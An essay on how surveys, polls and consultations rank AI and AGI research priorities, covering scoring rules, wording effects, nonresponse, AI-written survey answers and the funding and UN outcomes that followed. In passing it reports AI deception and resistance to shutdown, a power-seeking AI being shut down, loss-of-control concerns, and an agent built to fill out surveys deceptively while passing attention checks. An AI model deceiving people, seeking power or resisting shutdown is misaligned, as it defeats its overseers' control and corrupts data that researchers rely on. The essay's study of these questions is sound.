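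In *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, BetaKit then counted keywords in the published replies. Words about economic benefits appear in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Words about ethical harms appear in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concludes that Canadians are as concerned about harms as they are excited about benefits.

Keywords can't support that conclusion, because people can mention a benefit without being excited about it, for example by writing that economic growth is no excuse for spying on people. Much of the vocabulary also came from the questions, since eight of the ten most common word families (ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent and education) already appear in the department's questions or their headings. "Environment" appears there only in the phrase "business enabling environment",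 so some replies that used the word may not have been about nature. Still, the count gives a figure that other people can check, which the official summary doesn't.

### Where the public and researchers differ

The UCL survey of 4,260 AI researchers allows a closer comparison because it reused questions from British public surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to pick possible negative effects of AI from a list that the UK's Office for National Statistics had used in 2023. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social contact among researchers.

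Researchers and the public disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public, and 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28%. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, so small differences mean little. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between the British researchers and the rest.

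Some apparent disagreements between researchers and the public arise because more of the public has no opinion. When asked whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work, 47% of academic researchers and 37% of the British public said yes. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among those who gave an opinion, about 49% of each group said yes.

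A difference between the public and researchers over explanations matters more for research. When weighing a system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions, the public cared more about explanations than researchers did. If the public's view counted, work on making AI decisions understandable might rank higher. Privacy, which came first in the Polis conversation with Americans but is missing from O'Brien and colleagues' ranking, might also get more attention.

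### Can lay people judge research?

A strong argument against letting the public rank research is that comparing two projects requires estimating how likely each is to succeed, what it would cost and whether other people are already doing it. Few people outside the field can say whether $10 million would buy more progress in interpretability or in monitoring AI agents. Even on LessWrong, three in ten voters passed on a very general statement about technical research.

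Many AI researchers seem to accept some version of this argument. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the UCL survey, finds that they tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the view that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. They also want the public involved "downstream", when people use the technology, rather than "upstream", when researchers decide what to develop.

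The American poll gives some evidence against the deficit model. It tested people on what AI can already do, and the highest scorers were the most cautious: 71% of them wanted expert-level AI either never developed or developed only once shown to be safe, compared with 45% of the lowest scorers. But the test counted it as correct to believe that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, which may have raised the scores of people who already feared AI. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favor. The link between knowledge and caution therefore depends on how the pollster measures knowledge.

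A project's value depends on how much each outcome matters as well as on how much the project would change it. Experts are better placed to estimate the change, but how much an outcome matters depends on what people value. Suppose that one project would cut the harm from deepfakes by 10% and another, at the same cost, would cut the harm from job losses by 4%. If the two harms are equally bad, the first project is better. If job losses are three times as bad, the second is better, because its 4% cut is worth as much as a 12% cut in the harm from deepfakes. Technical knowledge can't settle how bad one harm is relative to the other, and the people who would lose their jobs have a good claim to be asked. The James Lind Alliance relies on similar reasoning when it gives patients as much say as clinicians.

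The reply works less well for AGI than for asthma, because nobody has experienced the outcomes. How bad people think an outcome is may also depend on how likely they think it is, and its likelihood is partly a technical matter. *Deliberative Polling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests informing people thoroughly before asking them about AGI, arguing that a short introduction doesn't let them think through the full range of outcomes. A thorough briefing would help, but whoever writes it would gain a lot of influence over the answers.

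Organizers could also ask the public to weigh outcomes against each other and ask specialists to estimate how much each project would change those outcomes. None of these polls, Polis conversations or consultations did that.

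## How respondents, wording and scoring change the ranking

The same survey answers can rank different topics first, depending on how the organizers combine them. Suppose ten people rate two research topics from 1 to 5. All ten give topic B a 4, while six give topic C a 5 and four give it a 1. Topic B ranks first by average rating, at 4 to 3.4, but topic C ranks first if the organizers count how many people gave each topic a 5.

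| Scoring rule | Topic B | Topic C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.0 | 3.4 | B |
| Top-box share, counting only 5s | 0% | 60% | C |
| Top-box share, counting 4s and 5s | 100% | 60% | B |
| Head-to-head vote | 4 | 6 | C |

The mean suits a funder who spends one budget on everyone's behalf, because it reflects how low the four dissenters rated topic C. It also treats every step on the scale as equal, and the promise score does this twice because it is calculated from two means.

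Top-box share suits someone looking for enthusiasts, such as a university that is staffing a new research group and doesn't mind if other people think the subject is a waste of time. A head-to-head vote suits a committee that must pick one topic and needs a majority to accept it, though it ignores how strongly the losing side objects. Polis, which rewards support across groups, would favor B. No rule is right for every purpose, so organizers do best to choose one before they see the answers and to publish the full distribution of ratings so that readers can apply a different one.

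### Two at a time

Pairwise comparison extends the head-to-head vote to a long list. Each respondent sees a series of pairs and picks one item from each. Respondents can't call everything important, and, as with ranking, people who tend to give high ratings get no extra influence.

In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes a version he developed with Karen Levy that also lets respondents add items for others to vote on. The New York City Mayor's Office started with its own list of ideas and used the survey to collect residents' ideas for the city's sustainability plan.

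A list of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 105 areas on IAPS's list would make 5,460. Nobody can judge that many, and the organizers have to estimate the ranking from a sample of them. A common way is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a strength *s* and assumes that

chance that item *i* beats item *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Software then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. In the example above, C's six votes to B's four would make C one and a half times as strong as B.

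The model assumes the items can be lined up from weakest to strongest, which isn't always possible. Suppose one person prefers A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model would score all three items equally, although a majority prefers one item in every pair. Pairwise votes also don't show whether any item is worth funding, because an item can rank first just by being better than the others on the list.

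### Should experts count for more?

Whoever sets the respondents' weights can change which topic ranks first. If the six people who gave topic C a 5 counted double, its mean would rise to 4.0, level with B, and any greater weight would put C first. If the four who gave it a 1 counted double instead, its mean would fall to 2.7 and it would lose the head-to-head vote by 8 to 6.

The argument for giving specialists more weight is that they know what other people have already tried and roughly how hard the next step is. But they also tend to depend on their field for their living, and their knowledge of it may not carry over to other subjects. Grace and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of non-technical factors. Forecasting groups can address this by giving more weight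 to people who have been right before. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who correctly judged which research would matter most, so the weights in a priority survey have to be based on job titles, publications or what respondents say about themselves. A reasonable compromise is to give specialists more weight only on tractability and to publish the unweighted ranking too.

There is little measured evidence on whether researchers rate their own field too highly. One hint comes from the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could fully take over. They named computer and mathematical jobs most often (91 answers), ahead of jobs in the sciences (77) and health care (56). AI researchers may overrate their own trade, or they may have thought first of jobs they know. The deep-learning theorists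 in the IAPS survey gave their own areas low marks, which is a small piece of evidence in the other direction.

Organizers could test whether respondents favor their own field by having each person rate it and several others picked at random, then comparing insiders' and outsiders' ratings of each field. None of the large AGI surveys seems to have done this. Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because insiders might have good reasons for rating their field higher. Organizers who record each respondent's field could at least recalculate the ranking without people's ratings of their own field and see which items move.

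### Ranking questions by what the answers would change

A problem can be extremely important even if research on it would only confirm what everyone already expects. Scoring questions by value of information accounts for this, because it ranks them by how much their answers would change a belief.

Say that someone puts a risk at 10%. A certain question has a 20% chance of a "yes", which would raise the estimate to 30%, and an 80% chance of a "no", which would lower it to 5%. The expected shift is

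0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points

The two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, have to average 10%. Otherwise, the person should change the current estimate before hearing the answer.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied this idea to the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Most of them work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions better and more useful. They measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *p* is the old estimate and *q* the new one, it is

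*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of a question is the average of *D* over its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues then divide this by the value of finding out for certain whether the extinction will happen, which is the most that anyone could learn.

By this measure, the question in the example scores about 14% of the maximum. Another question might have only a 5% chance of a "yes", but a "yes" would raise the estimate to 90%. Both questions have an expected shift of 8 points, yet the second scores about 30%. The choice of measure therefore matters here too, because this one gives higher scores to questions with an unlikely but nearly decisive answer.

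### The conditional trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term prediction. Each interview took about an hour. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then named events that would be signs of greater danger if they happened by certain dates, typically 2030, 2050 and 2070, and estimated how much each event would change that probability. The resulting chain of events is called a conditional tree. Interviewees knew they would earn $1,000 if one of their questions was among the most valuable.

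A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters screened these, spending about a minute on each, and colleagues who knew the specialists' views well screened them on the specialists' behalf. A shortlist of 13, including two popular questions from forecasting websites, then went to the same eight superforecasters and to 11 specialists. The specialists, who had less time, answered only three or six questions each. The superforecasters later rated two more of the institute's questions and eight more from the websites.

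Nine of the institute's 13 questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten from the websites. Among questions due by 2030, the institute's were on average nine times as informative as the websites' (p = 0.025). The comparison somewhat favored the institute, because most of its questions had already done well in the screening, while it chose the websites' questions for their popularity. Users of those websites also aren't trying to find the most informative questions. Still, the interviews raised subjects that the websites had neglected, especially alignment and specific harms from AI.

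For the years after 2030, each of the three questions in this table ranked first among the superforecasters under a different scoring rule. The second column of scores adjusts for people who tend to give high or low values. The third shows how often each question beat the others when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers.

| Event by 2050 or 2070 | Mean share of maximum | Mean adjusted score | Wins in resampling |
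|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world responds ineffectively | **6.34%** | 0.08 | 67% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 1.59% | 0.53 | **87%** |
| Spending on AI is high, but signs of safety are poor | 0.54% | **0.67** | 64% |

In a group of eight, one person's answer can largely determine the mean. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, free movement or the internet. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but one superforecaster gave it 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend the plain mean because an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make the order reliable, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically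 significant.

The specialists' top-ranked question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070, which the superforecasters ranked seventh of 13. On average the specialists put the chance of extinction at about 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%, so it makes sense that different news would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split in another of the institute's projects, where the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. The two results aren't independent, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both projects and the specialists came from the same pool. If the split is real, averaging the two groups' answers would hide two quite different research agendas.

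The estimates were also unstable. Between July 2023 and the first half of 2024, two superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Many forecasters at first gave conditional estimates that contradicted their overall ones, and the survey software prompted them to try again. Once the earliest questions have answers in 2030, the institute could check whether people change their minds as much as they predicted.

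This method is limited as a guide to research because most of its questions are about events that people can only wait for. It also doesn't account for how much an answer would cost or whether it would change anyone's plans. If a government would pass the same law whether the risk was 5% or 30%, the question in the worked example has no value to it, however much the answer would change its estimate.

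### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Answers given as dates or probabilities still depend heavily on wording, even though they mean roughly the same thing to everyone. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, one random group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated the same for every *occupation*. The answers should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

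*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations in the 2016 survey, and the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. But the two versions of the question differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Those asked about occupations first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have brought particular obstacles to mind.

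Another experiment in the same survey changed less. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight.

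A change of format can double a forecast, and this is an even greater concern for priority surveys, because an importance rating of 4 has no natural unit. In the same survey, respondents read Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. If the survey had asked only about importance, the problem would have looked like a top priority.

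Some changes of wording have no visible effect. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize safety research, half of the 2023 respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI systems, and their answers matched everyone else's. Other changes do affect answers, so organizers have to test their wording. AI Impacts has people think aloud as they answer a draft, and gives random groups different versions of the final questions. Comparing the groups shows how large an effect is, but not which version is right. Organizers of a priority survey can rank the items separately for each version and trust those that keep their places. Scores from two surveys with different wording shouldn't go in the same table.

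Organizers can also introduce an error when they report the answers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. But if the state of AI in 2030 is ambiguous, 23% of panelists could choose the rapid scenario in every plausible future, without it ever being the most popular choice. The institute corrected the wording after criticism that included Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new wording.

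### The people who don't answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, down from 21% of a smaller list in 2016. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted that we can learn much about the whole field from such a survey, since researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened it.

The possible damage is easy to calculate:

true share = response rate × share among respondents + (1 − response rate) × share among everyone else

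In the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, 70% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research. If only 50% of non-respondents agreed, the true figure would be 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 50 = 53%. The survey's result would then be 17 points too high, although its margin of sampling error was only about 2 points. A majority of the whole field would still have wanted more priority if at least about 46% of non-respondents agreed.

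AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives measurements that make an error this large less likely. The staff looked up many of the people who hadn't replied and found that women took part at only 66% of the overall rate, and people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia at 84%. The women who did reply expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, so at that rate they would be roughly 6.6% of respondents, a shortfall of 3.4 percentage points. Even if women and men differed by 30 points on some question, this would move the overall result by only about 1 point. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of disaster, so their lower participation probably made the results look less alarming.

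Opinions are harder to check than demographics, because people who don't reply can't be asked why. AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that worried people would have no special reason to accept. It also paid respondents and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

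This is good evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 5%, though it comes from the people who ran the survey. It doesn't rule out that non-respondents differ in other ways. Even with the remedies, most of the people contacted didn't respond. AI Impacts points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, but the two surveys differed in too many ways to show how the payments affected response rates.

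Smaller priority surveys, such as IAPS's, have done much less to study their non-respondents. A useful next step would be to pick a few dozen non-respondents at random and pay them well to answer two or three questions.

### Answers that nobody wrote

Survey organizers can no longer assume that a thoughtful answer came from a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that completes surveys by itself while playing a consistent character. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), the program passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. That paper also cites work in which a small number of fake responses, written to match chosen demographic groups or political views, could influence a poll's estimates.

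An experiment like Westwood's shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others overstate the danger by treating different risks as one. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found no such infiltration yet. Two of that study's authors also work for Prolific, although an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous. Many suspected bots may be human. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes a global trade in which people with poor English fill out surveys for money.

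On at least some websites, people who paste in a chatbot's answers are a more common problem than fully automated respondents. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 paid participants in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of using AI for their written answers, but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These are estimates, because nobody knows for certain who used a chatbot, and they would include people who only wanted help with grammar. The survey found no fully automated respondents, but tools for automating responses were not yet widely available.

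Xu and Malkin tested ways to reduce respondents' use of AI, with mixed results. On Prolific, suspected use fell to zero when they asked people not to use AI, but the drop could be chance because each group had only 50 people and suspected use was already low. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copying and pasting reduced AI use but also made the answers worse. They recommend recording keystrokes and including questions aimed at AI. The three commercial AI agents they tested often identified themselves as AI and declined to take part, but a program built to deceive, like Westwood's, would not do this.

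Software that detects AI-assisted survey answers is improving, but the answers are also becoming harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) collected real answers to three public surveys and had AI models polish them, imitate particular respondents, or complete whole questionnaires as agents. A final step removed signs of machine style. The paper's detector can judge all of a person's answers together, because variation in length and effort between answers can reveal more than any single answer. But a priority survey that consists mostly of ratings may contain almost no text to judge.

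Nobody seems to have measured how common machine-written answers are in surveys about AGI. Most of these surveys don't pay respondents, which removes the usual motive for fraud, but someone might still want to influence the result. In the Millennium Project's Delphi, which had a public access code, about 20 fake raters would have lifted decentralized AGI from 45% approval to 50%, level with the winning model.

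Inviting each researcher personally, as AI Impacts does, can help keep outsiders from responding. But an invited expert can still have a chatbot answer the questionnaire. This would do the most harm in open questions, because organizers ask them to find unfamiliar ideas, and AI-written answers tend to be less varied than human ones.

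## Whether the results change what is studied and funded

Citations are the easiest sign of uptake to find, but they show only that somebody knew about a survey, not that it changed their plans. The evidence is better when a later agenda or policy document repeats one of the survey's questions, proposals or definitions closely enough for readers to recognize it. A funder can go further by naming the surveyed topics in a call for grant applications. The most important question is whether the survey moved money that would otherwise have stayed where it was. This is very hard to prove, because nobody can observe what the funder would have decided without the survey.

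Others have copied some items from surveys about AGI, but none of these surveys seems to have led to a grant call, let alone shifted funding in this way.

### Wood's questionnaire and the Millennium Project

In 2023 David Wood compiled *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, a Transpolitica questionnaire that anyone could answer. He was then a member of the Millennium Project's AGI study team and co-chair of the project's British branch. Transpolitica told participants that the questions drew on the study's interim findings and that the results would go back into the study. The Millennium Project, however, said that the survey was inspired by its interviews but was not part of the study.

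Some of the survey's material comes from the study. Question 23 asks for the best template for governing AGI and offers nine answers, including the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A note under the question describes many of these bodies as "too static". Jerome Glenn made the same objection to the WTO and the IAEA in his paper for the European Commission, and Wood probably took it from there.

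The survey answers seem to have had no such clear influence on the project's later work. One respondent pointed out that military AI would be the most dangerous kind and would escape the restrictions on civilian AI, yet the rules in the later Delphi covered only nonmilitary AGI. Another respondent, José Cordeiro, was on the study team, so if one of his ideas appeared in both the survey and the Delphi, nobody could tell whether it came from the survey.

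Several participants found the questionnaire's definition of AGI too long or too vague, and their comments may have influenced Transpolitica's own second round, *Anticipating AI-30*. Its questions are about whatever AI systems exist in 2030, to "sidestep fruitless debates over terminology".

Transpolitica also promised to share this second round's conclusions with participants in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The form had opened on 1 September, two months earlier. The survey's page still invites people to submit answers. Transpolitica doesn't seem to have published any conclusions, and there is no sign that any reached the summit.

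The British government had its own advice on the same subject. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* and a companion paper, and it wrote the scenarios specifically for the summit. To have any influence, an open questionnaire would have had to offer something these experts had missed and reach the right officials in time.

### An AGI panel for former presidents

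The Millennium Project's strongest claim that its results were used involves the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. At its 2024 meeting in Seoul, the Council called for a panel of experts on AGI. According to The Millennium Project, the Council asked Glenn to form and chair the panel because of the project's study.

The Council's declaration from that meeting supports this account. Wood quotes it at length in a blog post, *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). In the declaration, the Council states that most AGI experts agree AGI would be able to "edit its code". The project's Phase 1 definition includes the same unusual condition in a nearly identical sentence. Either the Council copied the definition or Glenn helped to write the declaration, and in both cases the declaration reuses wording from the study's organizers. The Delphi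 participants never rated the definition, so the study isn't evidence that most experts agree with it.

Four of the panel's nine members had already taken part in the study. Mariana Todorova and Glenn were organizers, and Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn were among the 55 people whose views the project collected. The other panel members included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University.

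On 28 May 2025 the project announced the panel's report in The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy
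- a framework convention, with stricter rules for riskier systems and "red lines" that developers must not cross
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible

Research is a small part of this program. The panel put alignment and control research first among the purposes of UN governance, and the convention might include joint research facilities for riskier kinds of AGI. But none of the four measures, as Wood quotes them, would fund particular research or set priorities among research problems.

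The main demands also predated the panel. In September 2024, The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), with 230 signatures, had already called for a special session on AGI, a UN convention on AI and possibly a specialized agency. A year earlier, Transpolitica's questionnaire had listed a UN working group on an AGI convention as a possible starting point. Respondents to the Delphi rated such ideas, but their ratings don't seem to have decided which ones the panel recommended. They slightly preferred a body of governments, companies and other groups to a UN agency, but the panel recommended studying the agency.

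### What the UN has done since

The UN was already setting up other bodies when the AGI panel reported. The AGI panel itself wrote that one of them, an international scientific panel on AI, was created by the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly approved the scientific panel and a global forum on AI in August 2025, the news agency UNB reported the following month. The plan for the scientific panel came before the AGI report, so the report can't have caused it.

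Supporters of the AGI report continued to promote it. According to The Millennium Project, in September 2025 Glenn and Todorova lobbied for a special session, and the Council adopted a declaration that mentions AGI. Glenn (2025) writes in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that the report came up at a Council dinner for Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, along with UN reform and the choice of the next secretary-general.

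By March 2026 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and public figures known for its warnings about limits to growth, had joined the campaign. In an open letter, it asked for the report to be distributed immediately to member states and for a briefing on its contents, leading to a special session. Ten months after the report came out, its supporters still thought governments needed to receive it. In June the Assembly held an informal briefing, but it was about the scientific panel, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

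*Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council, still listed the special session under "For Discussion" that May. Glenn also quoted a message from Bengio, who had become co-chair of the scientific panel. Bengio regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI, although one group dealt with misalignment and related safety problems. He wrote that most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow, because some members from industry and academia were resisting more hypothetical topics.

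The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. In September the scientific panel published a brief on the subject that Bengio had expected it to leave out. The brief's title refers to the risk of losing human control and to evidence from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the brief warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Judging by the brief's title, the incident did more than the expert report to get the subject onto the panel's agenda.

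But Borenstein also reports that President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two months later, in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. The framework resembles the AGI panel's proposed convention, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) doesn't mention the panel, and by then many other people were asking for something similar. The next day he told the Security Council to use the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Assembly doesn't seem to have scheduled a special session on AGI.

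The Millennium Project's study therefore probably helped Glenn get a hearing at the UN, and its definition appeared in a declaration by former presidents. But the UN's new institutions have other origins, and nothing suggests that the Delphi's ratings changed what anyone studied. The project has since moved on to another real-time Delphi, which asks how AGI could strengthen social coherence by 2035. In *AGI and Social Coherence* (Wood, 2026), a reader suggests that the best AI systems should answer it too.

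### The IAPS ranking arrived after the money

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their ranking of technical research areas for people who allocate budgets. On the summary page, they ask Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to consider funding the most promising areas. If the government won't pay directly, they suggest tax incentives, subsidies or listing research gaps as official priorities. They also want AI companies to let research organizations with little money use their models for free.

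No funder or government seems to have cited the ranking as a reason for a grant. An official could have acted on it without saying so, and outsiders would not know.

Overlap between the ranking and later grants is weak evidence that the survey influenced funding. Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The areas included tests of whether models can hide dangerous behavior, and detecting hidden abilities came sixth in the ranking. But the call closed in April 2025, before O'Brien and colleagues published, so the published ranking could not have influenced the choice of areas.

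The call also included theoretical work on inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that a training method tends to find. This topic is closely related to the survey's lowest-ranked area, how training algorithms search for good solutions. If Open Philanthropy had waited for the ranking, it might have dropped the topic or decided that three or four raters were too few to overrule its own staff.

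The summary page also describes evaluations, oversight tools and multi-agent work as "undercapitalized relative to risk". The survey can't establish that, because it measured what specialists thought more money would achieve, not how much each area already received. A funder would need to compare the ranking with a list of current grants to see which highly rated areas had almost no money. O'Brien and colleagues could later check whether that had changed.

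### Agendas that nobody voted on

Some of the best-funded research agendas in AI were written without a survey. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a short document on research priorities, mainly by Daniel Dewey, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and a longer one called *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. "Survey" in that title means an overview, not a questionnaire. The longer document drew on the priorities document, a list of strategic projects by Luke Muehlhauser, the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and suggestions from the Future of Life Institute's volunteers and other researchers.

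The questions range from law and economics to ways of containing a dangerous AI system. One is how far ahead people can predict that machines will take over most of an industry: 20 years, 10 years, 6 months or not at all. The institute did not rank the questions. It told potential grantees to treat them as suggestions and to propose other relevant topics.

Soon afterwards, in January 2015, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the institute, and that summer it chose 37 projects to receive about $7 million in total. This comes closer than any AGI survey to meeting the strictest test of uptake, since few funders were then interested in AI safety. But the list was part of a campaign that also included a conference and an open letter, and Musk had been worried about AI before any of them. It isn't possible to say how much he would have given without the list, or whether the same researchers would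 have proposed similar projects.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and James Manyika co-chair AI2050, a philanthropic program that gives fellowships to researchers who work on its list of ten "hard problems". Manyika compiled the list, *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, from the two men's earlier work and conversations with experts. The current version dates from June 2023. Schmidt's philanthropy announced $125 million for the program in 2022, so the list guides money that was already available.

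The problems are also so broad that it would be hard to find AI research they exclude. The second covers bias, factual accuracy, security, privacy and explainability, among other things, and the tenth is what it means to be human in the age of AI. A problem can count as solved if there is enough progress to stay ahead of new difficulties. Almost any AI2050 fellowship will match the list, so counting matches would not show much about whether the list affected the choice. Matches with a narrow list would be much better evidence that the list had an effect.

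*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) involved more consultation. An eight-person committee drafted it by combining the International AI Safety Report with about a dozen existing agendas, then sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented in writing and in person. After several rounds of changes, the organizers published the final version on 8 May. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It aims to record points of broad agreement and does not rank priorities.

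Song and colleagues considered whether rivals would have reason to share the results of research, a criterion that priority surveys have mostly ignored. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. By this criterion, methods for verifying how an AI system behaves might be worth funding jointly even if another topic were slightly more important, because companies and governments would be more likely to use the results.

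The Consensus doesn't seem to have led to a grant program of its own, and its influence would be hard to separate from that of its sources. One source was a list of priority areas for a grant scheme run by Britain's AI Security Institute. If the institute funds a topic from the Consensus, it may just be following its own earlier list. Another source was the 2024 review by Usman Anwar and colleagues, which also supplied most of the items in the IAPS survey, so the Consensus and the survey were bound to overlap.

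Some of the same people also took part in more than one of these efforts. Russell worked on the 2015 priorities, served on Glenn's AGI panel and helped draft the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and Xue were on both the panel and the drafting committee. Staff from Schmidt Sciences, which runs AI2050, and from two British government bodies that fund AI safety research attended the Singapore conference. People can carry an idea from one agenda to the next, and funders can hear about it in conversation, without anyone citing a source.

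Shared wording only sometimes solves this problem. The 2015 list and the Singapore Consensus both distinguish between building "the right system" and building "the system right". Engineers have used this pair of phrases for decades, so the repetition doesn't show that one document influenced the other, even though Russell and Tegmark worked on both. The requirement that AGI can edit its own code is a better clue because it is unusual.

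### Counting funded priorities in medicine

Health researchers have a longer record to study. Some have counted how many of the priorities that patients and clinicians chose later received funding. This is a big improvement on collecting citations, but the count alone doesn't show how many projects the list made possible, because priorities that both groups consider important are the ones most likely to attract money anyway.

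Questions that just missed the list offer a useful comparison. Suppose a partnership discusses 30 questions at its final workshop and publishes a Top 10. Five years later, funders have paid for studies on 6 of the 10, and on 8 of the 20 that missed out. The estimated effect of being on the list is

10 × (6/10 − 8/20) = 2 extra questions funded

Simply counting successes would give six, but even two may be too high. The questions on the list were probably a little stronger to begin with, and some of their funding might otherwise have gone to questions not on it. With such small numbers, the difference could also be chance.

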